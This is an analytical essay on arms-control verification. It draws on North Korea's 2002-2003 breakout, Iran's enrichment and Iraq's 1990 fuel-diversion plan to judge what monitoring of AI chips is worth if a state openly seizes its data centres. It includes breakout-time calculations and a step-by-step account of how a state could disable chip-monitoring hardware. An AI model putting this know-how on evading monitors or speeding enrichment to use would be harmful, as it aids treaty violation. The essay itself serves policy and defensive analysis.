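In the hidden breach of 1992 and 1993, the agency took about nine months to get from the first mismatched samples to a finding of non-compliance, and it never learned whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms. In 2002, by contrast, it had a report ready by 30 December that listed each building and the date on which North Korea had cut the seals there. North Korea disputed its legal obligations but not the facts. The seals contributed little to this warning, because North Korea had announced its intentions in writing nine days before it cut the first one. The equipment and the inspectors did provide an exact baseline by showing that the rods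 were all in the pond, untouched, until 21 December.

After that the agency knew very little. It had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is, and could restore it only by taking new measurements on site. When an American official said in late February that the reactor was running again, the IAEA could see signs of activity in satellite images but could not confirm the restart.

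### Article X and the missing 89 days

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. North Korea cited American hostility and said that the IAEA had become a tool of it.

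North Korea argued that it could leave the NPT overnight because it had already given notice in March 1993. It had suspended that withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, so it claimed that only one day remained. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) describes the more common view, that the later announcement started a new notice period ending on 10 April.

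The text of Article X favours the common view, because it doesn't mention suspending a notice or counting the elapsed days toward a later withdrawal. A state that could do so could keep a withdrawal in reserve for ten years and then complete it overnight, citing events that nobody knew of when it gave notice. The other parties would lose the three months in which they might change its mind or prepare for its departure.

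The argument over the withdrawal date mattered less than one might expect. North Korea was in breach whichever date was right, because it had cut the seals and expelled the inspectors in December, when even by its own reckoning it was still a party to the treaty. The Security Council also did not use the extra 89 days.

Nobody has settled whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and cannot rule on who belongs to it, and the three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, issued no agreed statement. At the 2005 review conference, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate to one side. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* suggests why other states preferred to leave the matter open. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would have to either leave it unpunished, which would show other states that they could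 prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, or punish North Korea for using a right that Article X grants. The ambiguity also made it easier for North Korea to return.

### What other governments did

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board unanimously deplored the removal of the seals "in the strongest terms" and called on North Korea to readmit the inspectors. Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal. The Board postponed a meeting planned for late January, reportedly at South Korea's request, to give diplomacy more time. On 12 February it voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to find North Korea in further non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council.

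Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) describes how the UN Security Council handled the matter. On 19 February the Council passed the IAEA's report to a group of experts. A week later, news came that the reactor was running again. On 8 April China, with strong Russian backing, blocked an American attempt to have the Council publicly criticise North Korea. The Council met in private on 9 April, 109 days after North Korea had cut the first seals. Its president told reporters that the members had "expressed their concern", but the Council made no demand, set no deadline and imposed no sanctions.

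The Security Council's members had several reasons not to act. North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. China and Russia thought that only direct talks between Pyongyang and Washington could solve the problem. The invasion of Iraq, which began on about 20 March, had split the Council. Even the United States, which wanted the matter on the agenda, said in February that sanctions were not an issue for the moment. It also would not offer North Korea anything, because it refused to reward the North again for promises the North had already made. South Korea, which would have suffered most in a war, argued against both sanctions and an attack.

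There was little time for this. ElBaradei had warned on 31 January that Yongbyon could produce significant amounts of plutonium within six months. In March a group of former Clinton officials estimated that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons, and noted that North Korea seemed to be moving the rods out of reach of air strikes.

Talks among six countries began in August 2003. North Korea said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and in September that year it promised to give them up. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* estimated that the country had 15 to 38 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for three to nine bombs. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The explosion was small, probably under a kiloton, but it removed any doubt about the purpose of the programme. The Security Council then adopted Resolution 1718, almost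 four years after the first warning. The resolution imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty.

### Was the monitoring at fault, or the response?

One reading of this history is that the monitoring worked but governments did not respond adequately. Inspectors found that the 1992 declaration was false, verified the freeze, and reported its end on the day it happened. For months afterwards, the fuel rods were at worst still on their way to the reprocessing plant, so other states had time to respond. Fuel rods have to be reprocessed before they are any use in a weapon, whereas a state can use AI chips as soon as it seizes them. If governments could not use a warning this early and clear, better seals would not have helped.

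The 1994 crisis supports this reading. It involved the same reactor and mostly the same fuel rods, and the Security Council was no more united than in 2003. But in 1994 the United States threatened force, pressed for sanctions and then offered North Korea a deal, and the rods stayed in the pond for eight more years. In 2003 it did little of this. The 1994 outcome therefore owed more to what the United States was willing to threaten and offer than to the quality of the evidence, which was if anything worse than in 2003.

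The comparison has limits, though. By 2003 North Korea might already have had a bomb or two. It had also watched the United States invade Iraq, and in April it said the invasion showed that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent a war. An offer like the one it accepted in 1994 might no longer have been enough. Washington had also already used its easiest form of pressure. KEDO stopped the oil in November 2002 to punish the suspected covert enrichment, so by December North Korea had much less to lose by openly ending the freeze.

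A stronger response later did not reverse the outcome. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 and let the IAEA put its seals back, after Resolution 1718 and new talks that brought it fuel oil and the return of some frozen funds. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea again told the inspectors to leave. This time the inspectors removed the seals themselves, on 15 April, and left the next day. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May. The United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions wrote in 2011 that the sanctions had clearly not stopped the nuclear programme. But they were aimed at a state that already had the bomb, so we can infer little from them about what the same pressure might have achieved in January 2003, when North Korea had yet to reprocess the rods.

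Failures in the monitoring also made the response harder. Because nobody knew whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium before 1992, nobody could say in 2003 whether an attack on Yongbyon would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The American secretary of state believed that North Korea had one or two weapons, while South Korea's prime minister said that nobody had ever confirmed it. The uncertainty remains. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulates how inspectors might one day work out the reactor's history from the isotopes in the reprocessing waste. North Korea had let Blix's inspectors sample some of that waste, but not at the two sites where they suspected there was more.

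The enrichment programme was the more serious failure. The inspectors at Yongbyon did not find it, so monitoring failed before any response could, and the accusation that the programme existed led to the collapse of the freeze. The response was mostly to blame for the plutonium failure, although it is uncertain whether any response that governments would have accepted could have worked. Enrichment has since become a large part of the nuclear programme. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA tracked the construction by satellite because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

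## Breakout time, and what must follow detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé described this kind of failure four decades before North Korea cut its seals, in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Diplomats working on a nuclear test ban were then arguing mostly about how to detect a secret test. Iklé thought detection was only half of the problem, because a government considering cheating also asks how other countries would respond. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his central claim that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

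Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions to a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, and he expected little from most of them. He thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly. He also thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them for the sake of some larger policy.

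That left military measures. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, because a cheat gains if undetected and only breaks even if caught. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The deterrence condition from inspection games, $p > G/(G+L)$, gives the same result. If the cheat loses nothing when caught, $L$ is zero and $p$ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

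The argument assumes that the violator gets nothing from the agreement. A state that values the agreement loses something when the other side resumes testing, as an exposed cheat does in Gan's model when the race resumes. But if a state signed only to cheat, Iklé is right that other countries must do more than restore the balance. He wrote that they would have to accept a "double sacrifice" of a bigger defence budget and a more dangerous arms competition. The most effective response therefore also burdens the countries that carry it out, and a violator may doubt that they will.

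### Why democracies respond weakly

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and critic of arms control, restated Iklé's reasons for this doubt in a 1983 article on Soviet violations. Reagan's national security adviser recommended the article to the president, and a copy is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

Politicians fear that their evidence will not convince the public unless the violator admits the violation, and many have staked their reputations on the agreement. A leader who announces a violation also has to propose a remedy, which will probably cost more and frighten people more than carrying on as before. Iklé's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had stopped him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Politicians can also hope that the next round of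 talks will solve the problem, so it never seems a good time to accuse the other side. Allies can each use the others' reluctance to justify their own.

Wallop thought all this made arms control with the Soviet Union close to futile. Iklé did not go that far, and later ran the American government's arms control agency. Roberts adds that a treaty with many members is hard to enforce because a violation usually threatens only a few of them, a difficulty Iklé had less reason to consider because he was writing about two superpowers. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that do not want to act may also find it convenient to dispute the evidence.

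Open breakout and a good seal both remove this last excuse, but neither makes a response easier or gives a distant government a reason to join in. Roberts found that by 2001 the world had many more enforcement tools than in 1961, including specialised inspectorates and a more active Security Council. Even so, he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

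If governments respond slowly, an agreement can try to give them more time. Nuclear negotiators define breakout time as the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The definition leaves out building the weapon, which a state can do in small workshops that are hard to find. The response window is the breakout time that remains once other states know the state has broken the agreement.

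The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. For uranium, the calculation is roughly

$$T = \frac{W}{N \times s},$$

where $W$ is the enrichment work still to do, $N$ is the number of centrifuges, and $s$ is the work each centrifuge does in a year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little under one unit a year, say 0.9. By the IAEA's reckoning, a bomb takes 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

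Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. A state with plenty of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use, needs only about 1,500 more units because most of the work has already been done. The deal therefore limited both centrifuges and stocks. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1s, about half as many as it had been running, and to keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, down from several tonnes.

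| Limits in force | Centrifuges | Work still to do | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,500 units | 2 months |
| Centrifuges only | 5,060 | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Stock only | 10,000 | 4,400 units | 6 months |
| Both | 5,060 | 4,400 units | 12 months |

These simplified estimates ignore breakdowns, the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges, and the idle machines Iran already had. But they are close to the breakout times American officials gave at the time, which were two to three months before the deal and a year under it. Neither limit would have been enough alone.

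Monitoring was useful here even against open breakout. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA surveillance, and inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily. If Iran had started to reinstall the machines, other governments would have known within days and had most of the year left to respond.

The deal was also meant to make the response faster than the Security Council's response to North Korea had been. Under its "snapback" clause, any participant could declare Iran in serious breach. The old United Nations sanctions would then return within 30 days unless all five permanent members of the Council agreed otherwise (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This meant that a single veto, which normally blocks sanctions, was enough to bring them back.

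### The hidden route and the gradual one

Instead of making a dash at declared sites, a state can build a secret plant and enrich uranium there slowly, which arms controllers sometimes call "sneak-out". Iran had begun both Natanz and a second plant, Fordow, in secret, before others exposed them in 2002 and 2009. A limit on declared centrifuges does nothing to slow a secret plant, so protection depends on how likely inspectors are to detect it. For this reason, inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium mills and its production of centrifuge parts, which meant that Iran would have needed a secret supply chain as well as a secret plant.

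The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and from July 2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another. By October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Inspectors could report the growing uranium stock, but no single step amounted to a dash for a bomb. Iran used up nearly all of the time meant for responding to an open breakout without starting one.

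The most important step was enrichment to 60 per cent. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent requires only about 60 units of work per bomb, roughly 1 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed could do that in about five days.

Such a short breakout time was dangerous for Iran too, because it left other governments no time to wait and gave them more reason to attack early. Some scholars had expected it to deter attacks, since a state that can build a bomb quickly can threaten to do so if attacked. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* tests Iran against the three conditions that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann set for such a threat to work. The state must be able to make bomb material, have a great deal at stake, and have a programme that is not unmistakably military. Iran arguably met all three, but Israel and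 the United States attacked anyway. Tristan Volpe, whose work the article also discusses, suggests a reason. A state that is very close to a bomb can easily make others believe its threat to build one, but it struggles to convince them that it will hold back if they leave it alone.

### Iraq's plan to beat the inspection schedule

In 1990, Iraq planned a different kind of break, in which it would take nuclear material that the IAEA was checking and turn it into a bomb between two routine visits. Iraq had 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements, which France and Russia had supplied for research reactors. In mid-August, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the uranium. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) reports that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, demanded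 a bomb within six months.

The IAEA inspected the fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, according to Thorne, a former senior official in its safeguards department. Iraq planned to divert the fuel after the November 1990 inspection. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the metal for the bomb was to be ready by April 1991. On the usual schedule, inspectors would have returned in about May.

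Even a perfect seal on the fuel would not have upset this plan, because nobody would have looked at it until the next visit.

The plan left little time, however. The engineers expected to process one fuel element a day, so the whole stock would have taken almost six months. They would have begun with 107 fresh or lightly used elements, which were the easiest to handle and held about two-thirds of the uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* cites an IAEA estimate that the fuel would have yielded about 25 kilograms of uranium, enough for one low-yield device. Designing the weapon was also taking longer than Kamel had allowed, and several inspectors later estimated that Iraq could not have finished before the middle or end of 1991. A visit in May would therefore probably have exposed the diversion before Iraq had a working bomb. But by then Iraq might already have had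 most of the uranium, and it could have refused the visit.

Iraq ultimately extracted nothing. The processing plant was ready, and workers had already cut the ends off one fuel element, when the American-led coalition began its air war on 17 January 1991. Bombing then destroyed the building. During the heaviest bombing, the Iraqis moved the used fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland, according to the IAEA (1992), and they later showed inspectors where it was. The agency eventually accounted for all the fuel and removed it from the country.

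The coalition had stopped the project without knowing it existed. Inspectors learned of it only after Kamel defected in August 1995. The case shows that force can end a breakout, but it is no evidence that governments will use force when they detect one.

### Iran since June 2025

Governments knew far more about Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, and the inspectors never saw the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. A senior diplomat told Reuters that its condition was also unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

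The 12-day campaign, which the United States joined, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (The Mining Journal, 2025). Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which the strikes did not damage.

Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates the estimate to 13 June 2025 and reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. So little enrichment work remains that even a small surviving plant could finish it. About 830 IR-1 centrifuges,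 or far fewer of the newer models, could produce enough material for one bomb in a month. Because both the stock and the number of working centrifuges are uncertain, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence.

In June 2025, during the war, Iran's foreign ministry said that members of parliament were preparing a bill to leave the NPT, but Iranian state media reported that parliament had not made a decision. Iran had also threatened to withdraw if European governments used the snapback clause, according to the NESA Center's *Snapback Standoff Strike Irans Converging Timelines* (2025). Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran stayed in the treaty. A commentator in The Jerusalem Post noted that very little had changed after ten years of anticipation. By then Iran had lived through years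 of American sanctions and a bombing campaign, so the threat of UN sanctions had lost much of its force.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites. In October Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called access "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. Iran answered in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions permitted.

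The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. They said that inspectors had long been ready to return to the bombed sites and that no technical obstacle prevented it (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

### Reading a refusal

A state that shuts out inspectors gives other governments reason to suspect it, but how much reason depends on what else might explain the refusal. Iran might be hiding its uranium to build a bomb. It might want to keep the stock as a bargaining chip, which is how War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, interpreted its build-up before the strikes. Or it might fear that inspectors' findings would help someone choose the next targets. In November Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on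 its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep its data confidential.

The strikes made this last explanation more believable, so the refusal became harder to interpret. Suppose that other governments see a 10 per cent chance that a state is building a bomb. If a bomb-builder in peacetime is five times as likely as an innocent state to shut out inspectors, a refusal should raise their estimate to about 36 per cent. After an attack, an innocent state has its own reasons to refuse. If it would refuse 80 per cent of the time and a bomb-builder would always refuse, the estimate rises only to about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any state that has just been attacked.

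### Did the strikes show that a response can work?

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran was weeks from having bomb material in 2023, and that two years later it had lost every enrichment plant it was known to be operating. It has not tested a bomb or left the NPT, and other states with similar ambitions have seen that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran. In the terms used earlier, the strikes should have raised $R$, the penalty a state expects for an open break.

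The sceptical case rests on what happened next. *When Force Replaces Frameworks*, from the American think tank New America, argues that governments used to respond to a breakdown by trying to repair the system. North Korea's exit led to six-party talks, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspection powers. With Iran, it argues, governments have only dealt with each episode as it arose. The bombing did not settle the matter, since a second war followed within nine months.

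Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's enrichment programme, later told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst for the programme, which could not have gone ahead without it. Jafar had reasons to blame Israel, but Albright reports that Iraq's leaders decided to pursue enrichment only after the bombing, although Iraqi scientists had already been studying it. He also reports that the leaders wanted any work outside safeguards kept in the utmost secrecy. The strike removed a reactor that inspectors would have visited, and Iraq then spent more than a billion dollars on a programme that inspectors did not find for ten years.

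The sceptics have the stronger argument on monitoring. The strikes gained time by destroying plants whose locations were known, but inspectors lost track of the uranium as a result. Without inspectors, the attackers cannot be sure how much time they gained. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends on where the uranium is now. If most of it is buried under collapsed tunnels, the strikes may have gained years. If Iran moved it to an undiscovered site, the strikes may have led to a hidden build-up that is harder to detect than the open breakout inspectors would have seen.

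The strikes are weaker evidence about open breakout than either side tends to assume. American intelligence agencies judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable weapon, and inspectors were still in the country when the bombing began. Israel and the United States therefore attacked a state that was very close to a bomb but had not openly tried to build one. Both also had nuclear weapons and were far stronger than Iran in conventional arms. A government planning an open break could conclude either that it should keep a longer breakout time to stay out of danger, or that it should hide its preparations until it is too strong to attack.

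## What evidence on AI chips is worth when a state seizes its data centres

Suppose a state has 100,000 governed chips in a few declared data centres. It has joined a verification-based agreement, under which devices and inspectors monitor compliance with the limits but the chips do not enforce them. The state may run existing models (inference), but it may not train a new model with more than an agreed amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime of this kind. Each server sits in a sealed enclosure, cameras cover the aisles, and devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips. The government then decides to break the agreement openly.

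### The seizure, step by step

The government begins by expelling the inspectors. Other states know within hours, because the inspectors call home, and the seals and sensors add nothing to this warning. The expulsion is itself good evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. But the evidence does not stop the state from going further, and the random checks that would have caught covert cheating end with the expulsion.

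Next, technicians cut the monitoring. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the devices on the cables send the other side only hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. The state keeps the data and has to produce random pieces of it when auditors ask. A state that does not mind being seen can unplug the devices, but a covert cheat would find the system hard to beat because it would have to keep them sending plausible hashes that later audits would confirm.

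After the seizure, the other side knows to the minute when the hashes stopped, and receives nothing more. It also loses part of the record it already had. If auditors had not yet sampled last week's data, they can no longer check the hashes they hold for it. Cankaya's proposal would keep confidential data inside the building so that states will accept the monitoring, but this leaves most of the evidence with the state that is breaking the agreement.

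Technicians then open the enclosures. Every seal breaks and leaves a lasting trace, as designed, but no inspector can enter the building to see it. Inspectors might find the traces years later, but that would only confirm what everyone knew at the time.

The state may not need to open the enclosures, because chips that are only monitored will run without the monitors. It would have more work if the agreement limited how the chips connect to each other. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. Each pod could serve users, but the pods could not efficiently train a large model together. A fleet of 100,000 chips would make about 780 pods, which technicians would have to rewire before such training could run efficiently. The wiring,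 a form of tamper resistance, would cause this delay, and the seals would not add to it.

When the state finally starts its training run, satellites can pick up the data centre's heat, but it was also hot when it was serving users, so heat alone doesn't show that training has begun. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification that could each give separate evidence of compliance. Three need working equipment in or around the data centre: security features on the chips, devices on the network, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A fourth, interviews with staff, needs the state's cooperation. The other two, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services, might still report something, although Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be. Other governments would therefore know that the state had broken out, but probably not what it was training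 or how far it had got.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more confident about chips in monitored facilities, where they expect inspectors, cameras and sensors to prevent violations. If doubts remain, they count on a complete shutdown, which they call reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This depends on the operator obeying the agreement, but in a seizure the operator works for the government that is breaking it and can switch the power back on. They assess only technical feasibility and leave out conflicts over sovereignty, so their conclusion does not cover seizures.

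### How quickly the chips could be used

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation, the fleet performs

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

A training run at $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second passes $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 7 hours, the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 3 days, and $10^{26}$ FLOP after about 29 days. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to the government.

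| Chips seized | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A fleet of a million chips is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 1.12 million of them attributed to China.

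The table leaves out anything that would slow the state down. Training data and code have to be ready, chips fail during long runs, and a single run spread over several sites may not reach 40 per cent utilisation. Training could also be faster, because many chips now outperform the H100 and developers keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes this fleet 29 days to train would take it between half a day and about ten days a year later.

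After North Korea cut its seals in December 2002, other governments had months to make threats or offers, because the fuel rods had no military use until North Korea reprocessed them. AI chips need no such processing. They are already doing permitted work when the state seizes them, and switching them to forbidden work takes different software and perhaps different wiring. Plutonium metal, with its critical time of seven days, is a closer nuclear comparison.

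The result of a breakout is also harder to undo. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the state later agreed to delete its model, it could not prove that no copies were left. Barnett classes the subversion of monitoring as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

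That judgement depends on what the state trains. A model that only matches what other countries already have would give the state little advantage, however many copies it kept.

### What the evidence still provides

The evidence does not stop the run, but it can help other governments decide how to respond. Gan recalls that a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty cutting American and Soviet nuclear arms, distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Seals and counters can help a good deal with the first two.

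The most obvious value of evidence on AI chips is an alarm that is hard to dispute. A network fault could explain why one data centre went silent, but there is no innocent explanation if every site stops reporting within the same hour and the inspectors have been sent home. Nor does anyone have to work out whether a rogue company was responsible, which Baker and colleagues list as one of the harder problems in an ordinary violation.

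A careful government might try to make the alarm ambiguous by blaming the silence on a technical fault and promising to fix it. The fleet could perform about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a week of such delay. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance how many hours of silence count as a breach, and to keep that number small.

Earlier inspections also leave a verified count of the chips, from which outsiders can estimate how far the state could have got. By day 10, for example, the fleet would have performed about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the assumed utilisation. Outsiders would also know where the chips were. Baker and colleagues note that this could inform enforcement. An aggressor could misuse this information to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk.

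The estimate fails if the state has other chips, because even an accurate count of the declared chips would then understate what the state can do. Epoch AI searched public sources, looking only for large sites, and identified facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It could trace far more chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

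Good monitoring before the seizure can also show that the state had no large secret head start. Suppose inspectors had ruled out any diversion of 1,000 chips or more. A smaller diversion lasting a year would have produced less than $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which the full fleet can do in under four days. Other governments would then know that a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would still need at least 25 days. Without such checks, the state could have secretly used 10,000 chips to finish the model in under ten months, then seized the data centres to run it on a large scale.

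This assurance covers little beyond computation on declared chips. The state's engineers could have prepared the data, written the code and worked out better training methods in an ordinary office. Barnett discusses regular interviews with researchers as one way to check on such work, but acknowledges that limits on research may be difficult to enforce.

Tamper evidence is most useful against people who cannot expel an inspector. A company that tampers with its chips risks prosecution and the loss of its suppliers, so it has to hide what it did, as does a smuggler. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). A seal cannot bring back a smuggled chip, but if inspectors regularly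 visit the original buyer, a missing or altered chip gives them a lead. Even a government that plans to seize its data centres one day cannot do so secretly through a company that is still pretending to comply.

### Ability to attack and willingness to be seen

Researchers who design governed chips distinguish between kinds of attacker, though their categories differ. CNAS classifies attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear exposure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) quotes the CNAS definitions in full. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very significant resources and "are indifferent to this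 being discovered".

The seizure belongs in the openly adversarial group, but it does not quite fit that group's description. If the chips are only sealed, the state needs bolt cutters and electricians but hardly any money. It would have to spend heavily only if the chips resisted interference or disabled themselves. The same protection can therefore be very expensive to defeat covertly but cost almost nothing to defeat openly, because only a covert attacker has to avoid leaving a trace.

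Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can do. Commercial actors mostly look for weak points in software and licensing. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some chips physically. States have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it, but Ansari thinks even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger from a state is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

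Ansari therefore sets a different standard for each tier. Protection against companies and non-state groups should make getting round the rules more expensive than following them. Protection against states should make tampering detectable, as the IAEA's seals do.

A tier based on ability suits a state that alters its chips in secret, but it is incomplete as a general standard for states. A government has the same laboratories whether or not it wants to hide, so such a tier cannot separate covert cheating from open breakout. Ansari's point about scale also no longer applies in a seizure, because a state does not need to alter chips that would not have stopped it. Ansari also notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their nuclear facilities remotely. Once a state withdraws its consent, the IAEA has no way to read its own seals.

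### Would a state try to stay hidden?

Cankaya writes that members of an agreement wish to stay covert "even in the worst case", meaning a government that works with all its companies and has the best cyberattack capabilities in the world. This is the worst case in terms of ability, but the state still cares about being caught. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, relies on the same idea when it treats an adversary as having failed if anyone catches it even once.

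Other work limits its scope to covert cheating. Baker and colleagues want verification that works against states determined to hide violations, and leave enforcement to others. Scher and Thiergart also focus on covert violations. They rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but say the chips, which help to detect violators, need to be paired with enforcement. They rate chip counts and on-site inspections as feasible in less than a year. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the hardware. They expect states to be able to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress, but say that whistleblower programmes and intelligence work need little preparation. Those two layers are therefore among the ones that could start soonest, and they would still work after a seizure.

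It makes sense to design monitoring to catch covert cheating, because no camera or sensor can hold back a government on its own territory, and trying to build one that could would waste money. But "secure against a state" in one of these designs should not be read as a promise that the state will stay in the agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement together should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times, the 29-day run would take about eight years. Seals might come close to this against a state that has to hide, by limiting it to a few hundred chips, but they would not slow down a state that openly seizes its data centres.

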